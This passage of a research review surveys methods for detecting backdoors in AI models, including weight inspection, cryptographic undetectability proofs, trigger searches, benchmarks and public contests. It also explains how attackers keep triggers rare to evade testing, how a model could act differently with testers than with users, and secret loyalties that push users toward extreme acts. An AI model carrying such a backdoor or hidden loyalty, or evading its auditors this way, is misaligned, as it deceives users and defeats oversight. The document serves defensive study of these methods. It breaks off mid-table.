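The first row is a success for weight inspection. In all 40 cases, the reviewer correctly described what the backdoor did, even though it had no examples of backdoored models. It also relied on the evidence it was given. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines that revealed the backdoor, and only one when the brief permitted the change of address. A person could check a finding like this, unlike a bare probability.

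Inspecting the weights failed just as clearly on the adapters. They did have working backdoors, since the quick check caught 41 of the 48 without using the trigger. The backdoored models slightly favoured the wrong address even without the trigger. Bulut does not claim that inspection fails on adapters in general, because the study tried only one kind of summary on two kinds of adapter. For updates that changed all the layers, the quick check's lead of 46 to 40 over weight inspection could be due to chance.

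The reviewer did much worse on backdoors that the summary was not designed to reveal. It flagged 6 of 15 updates that sent an extra web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of an address. A different AI model proposed two other harmful changes, and the reviewer caught 2 of the 16 updates that contained them. Bulut interprets these results to mean that the method finds rules that replace a whole token in one of the places the summary examines. The tutor's slant does not depend on replacing any particular word, so a reviewer may find no line that reveals it.

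The AI reviewer may not be essential either. A short script that read the same summary page caught as many backdoored updates. It also flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, but its overall accuracy was not significantly lower than the reviewer's. Detection therefore depends mostly on producing the right summary, which requires some idea of what to look for.

In Bulut's small trial on a 1-billion-parameter model, the detection method flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test it against an attacker who knew the method.

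For larger models, Bulut cites a study by Yuchen Zeng and colleagues, who gave AI auditors the weights of models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and also let them run the models. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 backdoored versions, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Out of 103 unaltered public models, Opus flagged two, while Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. These results are encouraging for auditing in general, but they don't show how much the auditors could have learned from the weights alone.

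### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Bulut's reviewer wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean updates. Whether that rate is low enough to be useful depends on how common backdoors are.

Suppose a public hub used the reviewer to screen 100,000 models, 100 of which had a backdoor. At Bulut's rates, the reviewer would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

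In general, if p is the share of models with backdoors, s the share of those that the reviewer catches and f its false positive rate, then:

share of flagged models that are backdoored = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

| Models with a backdoor | Flagged models that really have one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which about half the models are backdoored, as in the top row. A flag is very informative in these collections. Nobody knows the share of backdoored models on public hubs, but the small number of confirmed cases suggests it is much lower.

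If one in 1,000 models is backdoored, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%, some 26 times lower than Bulut's, for half of the flagged models to be backdoored. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would have to run the detector on about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm. Bulut's test used 320 clean models, which is already a large number for this field, and Lelle's test on larger models used four.

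Running the same review again would not help much. Bulut found that five of the seven wrongly flagged updates were flagged again under a different brief, so most of the errors came from something in the updates. A different kind of check would help more. If the cheap check that runs the model made errors entirely independent of the review's, about 86% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. That is a best case, because both checks use the same AI reviewer and compare the update with the same base.

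Passing still lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor, in the example from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,600. This assumes that the backdoor is of the kind Bulut's summary was designed to reveal. If it is a one-character change, which the reviewer never caught, a pass is almost no evidence against a backdoor.

### Where weight inspection is worth trying

For the tutoring company, the value of inspecting the weights depends mainly on how the backdoor could have got in.

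| What the company wants to check | What weight inspection can offer |
|---|---|
| A copy that should be identical to a trusted original | A reliable answer from comparing hashes |
| A contractor's fine-tuned version of a small, trusted model | A good chance of finding a backdoor that uses an unusual phrase or substitutes specific words |
| An adapter for a trusted model | Good results in some tests and none in others, usually with a need for many labelled adapters |
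| A large base model from an outside developer | Very little, because there is no trusted version to compare and no practical way to make enough labelled examples |
| Any model from an attacker who knows the detector | No dependable protection |

The second row is the most promising, and a company can improve its chances of finding a backdoor there before the contractor delivers anything. It can write down what the contractor is supposed to change, ask for the complete fine-tuned weights as well as any adapter, and fine-tune several clean versions of its own for comparison. Weight inspection is usually fast once those are ready, so it makes sense as a first check, followed by slower tests for any model it flags.

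The history tutor falls mostly in the fourth row. No published study has used a weight-based method to find a backdoor like the tutor's in a model of the size schools would use. Bulut's adapter results suggest that the company would often learn more by running the model than by inspecting its weights, even without knowing the trigger.

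## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Someone may yet write a better detector than the ones that failed in those tests. For some backdoors, however, cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind. They cover particular kinds of model and attacker, and none covers a large language model poisoned through its training data.

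### The bank's loan classifier

In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. It does well when the bank tests it on records that Snoogle never saw.

But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to change any application very slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. It can then sell these changes to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's tests don't reveal the backdoor, because a genuine application almost never contains the right change by chance.

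Unlike the history tutor's backdoor, this one requires someone to enter the trigger deliberately, and its payload is a single yes or no instead of a fluent answer.

### What "undetectable" means

Researchers who call a backdoor stealthy usually mean that some existing detectors miss it. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to make a claim about every possible detector, so they used a definition from cryptography called computational indistinguishability.

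Suppose a referee secretly tosses a coin, then gives an auditor either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. An auditor who guesses will be right half the time. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no auditor with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better. Formally, for every efficient program A:

|Pr(A answers "backdoored" when given a backdoored model) − Pr(A answers "backdoored" when given an honest model)| ≤ a negligible amount

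The left-hand side is the program's advantage, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The definition also uses a security parameter n, which the attacker can increase to make the secret harder to find. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>3</sup>. An amount is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n<sup>2</sup>, 1/n<sup>3</sup> and the inverse of every other fixed power of n.

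This standard is hard for the attacker to meet, because the auditor may know the honest training method and exactly how the attacker plants backdoors, with only the key kept secret.

Goldwasser and colleagues define two main versions, which differ in what the auditor can examine:

- **Black-box undetectability** means that no efficient program can tell the models apart from their answers alone.
- **White-box undetectability** means that no efficient program can do so even with every weight.

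White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, since anyone who has the weights can also run the model.

Under either definition, triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs, or simple testing would expose the backdoor. One question in 500 sets off the history tutor's backdoor, so although its slant is hard to recognise, the backdoor isn't undetectable in the cryptographers' sense.

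### The black-box theorem

The black-box result applies to any classifier, whether it sorts text, images or numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a counterpart that produces models with a black-box undetectable backdoor. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

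The proof relies on digital signatures, which are pieces of data that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. A valid signature triggers the backdoor in the classifier. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor. An auditor who can't do that will see only the answers the original model would have given.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that this backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered applications does not help anyone without the key make a new one. Catching some of the fraudulent applications would therefore not help the bank much.

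Under the theorem, the backdoor may still be visible in the weights. An auditor who opens the model might notice components that check signatures, which the researchers did not try to hide. Even then, the auditor could not find an input on which the model misbehaves. The bank might therefore know that its classifier contained a signature check and still be unable to show what the check was for.

### The white-box theorems

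The white-box results are stronger but apply to far fewer models. They cover only random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, each with one layer of neurons between input and output. In a random Fourier feature network, the first set of weights is random, and training adjusts only the final set.

The attacker in these theorems uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if Snoogle proved to the bank that it had used that method and data, the model could still have a backdoor unless the bank also checked where the random numbers came from.

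Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the tampering geometrically. Plotted as points in space, the usual random numbers look like a fuzzy ball. The tampered numbers look like the same ball from almost every angle, but they form stripes when viewed from one particular direction, which serves as the key. In three dimensions, an auditor could turn the ball until the stripes appeared, but these networks have far too many dimensions to search that way.

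To show that no efficient detector exists, the researchers argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose somebody had an efficient detector that worked.
2. Take a set of random numbers that may or may not have hidden stripes, build a network on them and train the rest of it honestly.
3. Run the detector. Its verdict on the network would also reveal whether the numbers had stripes.
4. But telling striped numbers from ordinary ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid.

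Cryptographers have studied these lattice problems for decades and know no efficient way to solve them, even with a quantum computer. They are confident enough in this difficulty to base new encryption standards on it, so a working detector would also break that encryption. For the ReLU networks, the hard problem is finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another in a large random graph.

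Anyone who can compare one triggered input with the original can work out the backdoor's key and use it on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more serious weakness in the lattice-based version. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more effectively than the backdoor does, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage over other attackers.

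It is also unclear whether the method would work on deeper networks. Training a modern network adjusts all its weights, which could erase any pattern in the initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues did not expect poisoned data to produce white-box undetectable backdoors, because existing methods can often find the traces it leaves. They still conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is fair if it means that no detector can work on every classifier from every supplier. But the theorems do not show that any particular backdoored classifier would escape detection.

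### Extensions to larger networks and stronger auditors

In 2026 two teams extended the white-box results. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who modifies a pretrained image classifier instead of controlling its training. They prove that telling the modified model from a clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. The theorem covers architectures that people use in practice, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers.

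The clean model in this comparison is the original with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues show that the noise leaves every answer unchanged as long as the original model's top answer always scores far enough above the others. They argue that a fair detector should therefore pass the noisy version. That is reasonable, but honest suppliers seldom add noise to a finished model, and a buyer who had the original could see that the weights had changed and ask why. In experiments, the backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, and a buyer might notice the larger losses.

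Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the auditor's computing power. They proved that for a class of deep networks, no test of any kind can have an advantage much greater than

√(m/n)

where n is here the number of values in each input and m is the smaller number to which the first layer reduces them. If the first layer reduced a million values to 100, the limit would be about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is statistical undetectability. It allows the auditor a slight advantage, which some efficient tests do achieve, but even unlimited computing power would add very little to it.

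Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a network with this backdoor from an honestly trained one. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a different one to which the network gives almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. An auditor who could try every possibility would find pairs in both kinds of network, so finding them would not reveal a backdoor. The attacker's advantage is knowing how to find the pairs efficiently, and the weights contain hardly any evidence of that knowledge.

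The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a fixed range. Modern language models do not normally meet these conditions, since training changes their first layer too. The backdoor in the theorem also could not make a model write a slanted essay.

One result does apply to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe 2024 work by Kalavasis and colleagues that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. The method is far too inefficient to use in practice. It also compares backdoored models with models without backdoors that must themselves contain obfuscated programs, which would make any real auditor suspicious.

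| Theorem | Models covered | What the attacker controls | What the auditor has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | The finished model | Answers to queries, limited computing power |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | The random numbers used in training | All the weights, limited computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | The finished weights | All the weights, limited computing power |
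| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | The random numbers in that layer | All the weights, unlimited computing power |

### When a defender can win

The auditors in the table have to judge a whole model. A defender who only has to judge one input at a time has an easier task, which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study as a game:

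1. The attacker chooses an original function f, which answers yes or no to every input, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. The referee picks the trigger at random from those inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must give the wrong answer on the trigger but may differ from f on only a small share of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and must say which.

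If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- F is the class of functions from which both f and f* must come, such as all networks of a certain design.
- ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which f* may differ from f.
- VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible combination of yes and no. For three inputs, that means all eight combinations.
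- Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors", so the formula gives the trend and not an exact figure.
- The ½ is there because the defender can always guess.

If the constant were 1 and the class had a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender would have a 99.9% chance of winning against a backdoor that affected one input in a million. If the backdoor affected one input in 1,000, the defender could not guarantee doing better than guessing.

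A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against because the defender can use the suspect model's own answers to learn what the original would have output. The defender collects many small samples of those answers, predicts the answer to the suspicious input from each sample, and takes a majority vote. If the backdoor is rare, most samples contain no tampered answers, so most predictions agree with the original function. If the suspect model's answer differs from the vote, the model has probably been backdoored. Khilar groups this bound with two others as showing that detectability "scales with how often the behaviour deviates", but in this game more frequent deviation makes the defender's task harder.

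The bound is of little use to the tutoring company. Its backdoor affects about one question in 500, so the formula would require a class with a VC dimension well below 500, and language models with billions of weights are far more flexible than that. Christiano and colleagues also require a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to plant an undetectable backdoor. The tutor's attacker chose the war deliberately.

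Defenders with limited computing power are in a worse position, because the general voting method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. They also proved that, if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated function that proof uses, although a trained network might be hard to understand in a looser sense.

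Defending against a backdoor is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the tests the tree used for a given input. An unusually high count suggests that somebody added a special case for that input. This takes no more time than running the tree once, and it works because the defender can see which tests led to the answer. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences for other models but say there are few examples so far.

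### Why poisoned data may be different

An outsider who publishes poisoned text controls neither the random numbers nor the finished weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this attacker can't achieve the secrecy that cryptography provides.

Kaneko starts from the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels training examples by this rule and trains a model that shows the payload on triggers and behaves normally otherwise. Anyone who can recognise the payload can then use the model to tell triggers from other inputs. The model has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender who has as many examples can learn it by running the same training.

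The defender's copy of the rule is as accurate as the backdoor itself. If the backdoored model misses 15% of triggers and wrongly shows the payload on 2% of other inputs, the defender can expect a copy that is wrong on at most 15% of inputs. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant by this method. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the model's input, the defender can read it, and if it is in the weights, the model learned it from the same labelled examples.

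Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving the attacker and the defender equal numbers of examples. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model (attacker) and the reconstructed rule (defender) separated triggers from other inputs, with 0.5 being chance.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Secret but easy to learn | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
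| Secret and hard to learn | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Three published attacks | 0.79 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples for the hard rule but could not apply the rule to new ones. The rule was small by cryptographic standards, so the test mainly shows that ordinary training could not learn it.

The argument's main weakness as reassurance is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from discovering that a backdoor exists. The tutoring company has no examples because it doesn't know about the slant. If a teacher reported slanted answers about the war, the company could collect more and map which questions set off the backdoor, but the teacher would already have done the hardest part by noticing the slant.

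Kaneko also tried getting the examples from an existing trigger-reconstruction method. For triggers with one or two parts, these examples were as good as examples labelled with the attacker's own rule. More complicated triggers required more examples, and for triggers with ten parts, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

In the proof, the defender reruns the attacker's training. This is affordable for fine-tuning, which Kaneko's experiments used, but hardly anyone could afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model. The proof also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate. It therefore does not seem to cover the inductive backdoors that Betley, Cocola and colleagues demonstrated, whose triggers need not appear in the training data.

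The argument also doesn't cover a supplier or an employee who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 example in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They wanted to create a backdoor that nobody could trigger without the secret, even with full access to the weights.

### Undetectable in theory and unreliable in practice

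These theorems are weak evidence that inspecting a language model's weights is unreliable in practice. Stronger evidence is that detectors have missed backdoors that nobody had tried to hide, such as those in Bulut's adapters. No one has proved that an efficient detector for those backdoors is impossible, so someone may yet write one.

One of Khilar's experiments shows the difference between a detector that fails and a backdoor that is undetectable. In all eight models from the attacker who knew how the detector worked, part of the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the detector examined in the weights. The detector lost this evidence when it combined the scores into a single answer. In a white-box undetectable model, no efficient way of combining the scores would have revealed the backdoor.

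The proofs limit what an auditor can promise. If the underlying problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, the white-box theorems rule out a test that could certify any model from any supplier as free of backdoors, because such a test would have to work on the networks the theorems cover. A narrower certificate might still be possible, for example for models whose training an independent body had observed, including the source of the random numbers.

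The proofs' relevance to the history tutor depends on who planted the slant. If an outsider did it by publishing text, Kaneko's argument suggests that there is no cryptographic barrier to finding the rule, only the practical problem of getting examples. If the model's developer did it, they had the kind of control that the impossibility theorems assume, but no practical theorem yet covers a model like the tutor. The tutor's trigger is also much too common to qualify as undetectable.

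That gap may narrow. In 2022 the white-box proofs covered only networks with one hidden layer, but by 2026 they extended to image classifiers of a kind that people download and use. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion in Israel who did not co-write the paper, told Quanta Magazine that most theoretical advances in cryptography eventually matter in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend that researchers also look for ways to neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it.

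## Testing a model and searching for its trigger

The tutoring company could test its model by asking questions and reading the answers. This reveals a backdoor only if a question triggers it and somebody recognises the payload in the answer.

Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared backdoored models with clean versions fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks differed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points, and the researchers suggest that defenders watch for such shifts. But some scores rose, and the shifts were visible only in comparison with a clean version of the same model, which a buyer seldom has.

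### The odds of asking the right question

Suppose a share p of all questions meets the trigger, and testers draw n questions at random. Each question misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one meets it is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If one question in 10,000 meets the trigger and the testers ask 10,000 questions, the chance that at least one of them meets it is about 63%. Such a batch contains one triggering question on average, but some batches contain two or three, and about 37% contain none.

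Testers would probably need to see several slanted answers before they suspected anything, since one could pass for a mistake. The table shows roughly how many random questions they would have to ask for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, and how many for a 95% chance of meeting it at least five times.

| Questions that meet the trigger | At least once | At least five times |
|---|---|---|
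| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 9.2 million |

These figures hold only if every triggered answer contains the payload and the reviewer always recognises it. If 85% of triggered answers are slanted and a reviewer notices one slanted answer in ten, the effective share is p × 0.85 × 0.1. The chance of noticing at least one slanted answer in the 10,000-question test then falls from 63% to about 8%.

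### Reach against concealment

Testers will almost never type a secret trigger phrase by accident, but almost nobody else will type it without the attacker's help. If the trigger is a subject, both pupils and testers can set it off by asking about it, so an attacker who wants to affect more people has to accept a greater risk of discovery.

This trade-off gives the public only limited protection, because a popular service answers far more questions than its testers ask. Suppose an attacker wants no more than a 5% chance that 10,000 random test questions will include the trigger. The trigger can then appear in at most one question in 195,000. At that rate, if a million pupils each ask ten questions a day, about 51 questions a day will contain the trigger, or about 9,700 over a 190-day school year.

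More testing limits the attacker. If the developer asked a million random test questions, an attacker accepting the same 5% risk could trigger the backdoor on only about one question every two days. A large developer could run and grade that many tests automatically, though the grader would still have to recognise the slant.

The trade-off disappears if the model can distinguish testers from users, because a backdoor could then affect everyone except the testers. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which no short piece of text can capture. Their benchmark contains no triggers of this kind.

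### How trigger reconstruction works

A defender who has the weights can search for the trigger instead of waiting for a random question to hit it. This is trigger reconstruction, which the TrojAI programme favoured. In its usual form, it looks for the piece of text t that maximises

the average, over many ordinary prompts x, of P(payload | t and x)

where P is the probability that the model produces the payload when it receives t together with x. The search goes roughly as follows:

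1. The defender chooses a payload to look for, such as a particular sentence or compliance with harmful requests.
2. The defender adds a first guess at the trigger to a set of ordinary prompts and measures how probable the payload becomes.
3. The weights give an estimate of which token changes would raise that probability most. The defender tests the most promising ones and keeps the best.
4. The defender repeats this until the probability stops rising.
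5. The defender checks whether the resulting text is a planted trigger or something else that happens to have the same effect.

The third step makes the search practical because the defender tests a few promising changes instead of every possible phrase. But the estimates are rough, and the search can end on text unrelated to the trigger.

For this reason, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) consider the final check critical in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*. They paraphrase the prompts and slightly alter the suspected trigger, because a planted trigger and an accidental one may respond differently.

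Reconstruction is easiest with a classifier, which has only a few possible outputs, so the defender can try each one as the payload. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports good results on language models that sort text into categories. Even on these models, older methods recovered a one-token trigger for only some combinations of model and dataset, and they did particularly badly on a three-token phrase. A chatbot's payload could be almost any text, so the defender may not know what to search for.

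### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one language model, ten for each of 100 payloads. Entrants had the advantage of knowing every payload. They were also given the triggers for 20 of the payloads and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two scores, both from 0 to 1. Recall measured how closely the wording of an entrant's guesses matched the planted triggers. The other score measured how closely the model's output in response to those guesses matched the payload.

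| Method | Recall | Match with the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Best of three baseline methods, by recall | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not reported |

The winners could make the model produce the payload almost every time, but the top recall scores, around 0.16, were no better than random guessing. Random sentences score above zero because they share some words with the triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14, so the winners led by only 0.027.

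The two scores differ so much because the planted trigger is only one of many texts that can force a model to produce a given output. Maloyan and colleagues found that a search starting from a planted trigger could often move to a different text that worked better. Finding any text that works is enough for an attacker, but it doesn't prove to an auditor that the model has a backdoor, because clean models can also be forced into producing unwanted outputs.

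The competition used models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and search methods have improved since. But its entrants had an exact list of payloads, which the tutoring company would not have.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. The scanner is based on two observations.

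Backdoored models leak their poisoned training examples. All language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored ones reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. When the researchers gave a backdoored model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often wrote out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger.

A trigger also changes how the model processes its input and generates its output. One change is in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them. With the trigger present, the output was more predictable and less like the model's normal answer.

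The scanner uses these observations in four steps:

1. It collects 510 leaked texts from the model, using different settings to get varied results.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across the texts.
3. It adds each fragment to a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect on attention and output.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

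The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

score = γA + δE + ζD

A is the attention from the prompt to the fragment. E is mainly the entropy of the output, which is close to zero when one next token has almost all the probability and higher when many tokens are plausible. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the fragment is present. A trigger should lower all three, so the fragments with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

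The main test used models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and a backdoor that made them repeat one hostile sentence. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Results ranged from 12 out of 12 for one Microsoft model to 4 out of 6 for a small reasoning model. In the five failures, either the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or it was not included in the final ten.

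The scanner often didn't need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it or close variants could also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This makes a search easier, though how far a trigger can vary depends on the model.

No false alarms in 13 clean models is an encouraging result, but 13 is too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

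The scanner also depends on fixed triggers and works best with fixed outputs. In a smaller test, where the payload was insecure code that varied from one answer to the next, it detected five of six backdoored models. In one of the five, the fragment it found did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but its final step has to measure a change in behaviour. They measured how similar the answers were when looking for a fixed output, and used a security checker when looking for insecure code. Someone looking for a political slant would have to supply a way to measure it.

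All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned documents from its pretraining. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so outside auditors can't use it on closed models.

### ToxScreen

In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues tested trigger searches on a wider range of backdoors using ToxScreen, a set of about 800 backdoored models made from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, adopt a negative tone, label dangerous requests as safe, or express hostility towards one famous person.

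The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The same team argues in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know the payload. Every language model has many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, so a search for any unusual response would produce too many false alarms.

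The simplest method worked best. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 test settings and was among the top three in 17. Searches that used the weights to improve a guess, as trigger reconstruction usually does, never recovered the trigger and instead found general-purpose ways around the model's safeguards.

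The setup made the simple method's search much easier, because the list of candidates included the trigger and the researchers put each candidate in the right place in the prompt. A real defender could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. Even when the trigger ranked first, it sometimes hardly stood out. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the payload. In another setting, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger.

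To separate planted triggers from accidental ones, the team measured how strongly a small change in the input affected the link between the model's weights and the behaviour in question. They compared this measure with and without each candidate:

ρ = strength with the candidate / strength without it

Nearly all the planted triggers had a ratio below 0.80, while most false candidates were above it. In the team's earlier post, a search based on this idea recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the usual search. The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

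They also point out that a model is suspicious if many random inputs can make it behave badly, even if nobody finds the trigger. That could justify rejecting the model, but it doesn't show that someone attacked it, because many uploaders openly remove a model's safeguards.

The hostility towards a famous person is the closest match to the history tutor, because the subject itself was the trigger. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of answers about that person were negative, compared with at most 3% of answers to other questions. Hughes and colleagues call this backdoor "invisible to token-level input search" and to anyone who doesn't already suspect that the person is the trigger. A tester who did suspect this could find the hostility with a few ordinary questions.

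Some triggers were also broader than intended. In one model, a backdoor tied to one US president's name responded to two other presidents' names up to 97% of the time. A tester might find a slant while asking about a related subject. But Lamerton and Roger's main models hardly ever acted for the wrong politician, so testers can't rely on this.

ToxScreen's makers describe its backdoors as simple and made with few resources. A method that fails on them will probably fail on more careful ones, but good results on such a benchmark are harder to interpret. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, ask whether detectors that do well on standard benchmarks would work in practice. Hughes and colleagues summarise the study as finding that performance depends heavily on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

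### A public hunt in three very large models

Most of these tests used models much smaller than the leading ones. In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, invited the public to find backdoors in three models of 671 billion parameters each. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants had the complete weights and could question the models and inspect their internal activity online. They could practise on a smaller model.

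About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model, and three found the full trigger and payload in one of the large models. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. These are Jane Street's own figures, as relayed by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

Random questioning did not work for zxsimon's team. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports that questioning the models and studying their activity led nowhere, and that white-box methods made more progress. But having the weights was of limited use to most people, who lack the hardware to run a model of that size.

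The contest also shows that false leads can be convincing. Tushard found that certain harmless-looking instructions repeatedly made one model write less secure code for checking passwords, while very similar instructions did not. This looked like a backdoor and survived several checks, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. Tushard ruled out a promising lead on a second model by trying the same input on another model and getting the same response.

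The triggers were puzzles, and no attacker needed them to reach ordinary users, so the contest is weak evidence of how a slanted tutor would fare. But it suggests that motivated people with full access can fail to find a backdoor even when they know it is there, which the tutoring company wouldn't know.

### Auditing for a secret loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty serves a hidden beneficiary, and there may be no fixed trigger to reconstruct. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could expose such a loyalty only by asking the model questions. Their three main models encouraged extreme acts on behalf of one politician. They gave the auditors five levels of knowledge about these models.

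They tried five techniques at each level. The auditor could ask the model directly about its loyalty, write the beginning of its answer, or write the beginning of its supposedly private notes. The auditor could also remove the usual chat format, or let the model write the user's messages as well as its own. They made 30 attempts with each technique, so each figure in the table is a share of 150 attempts.

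| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
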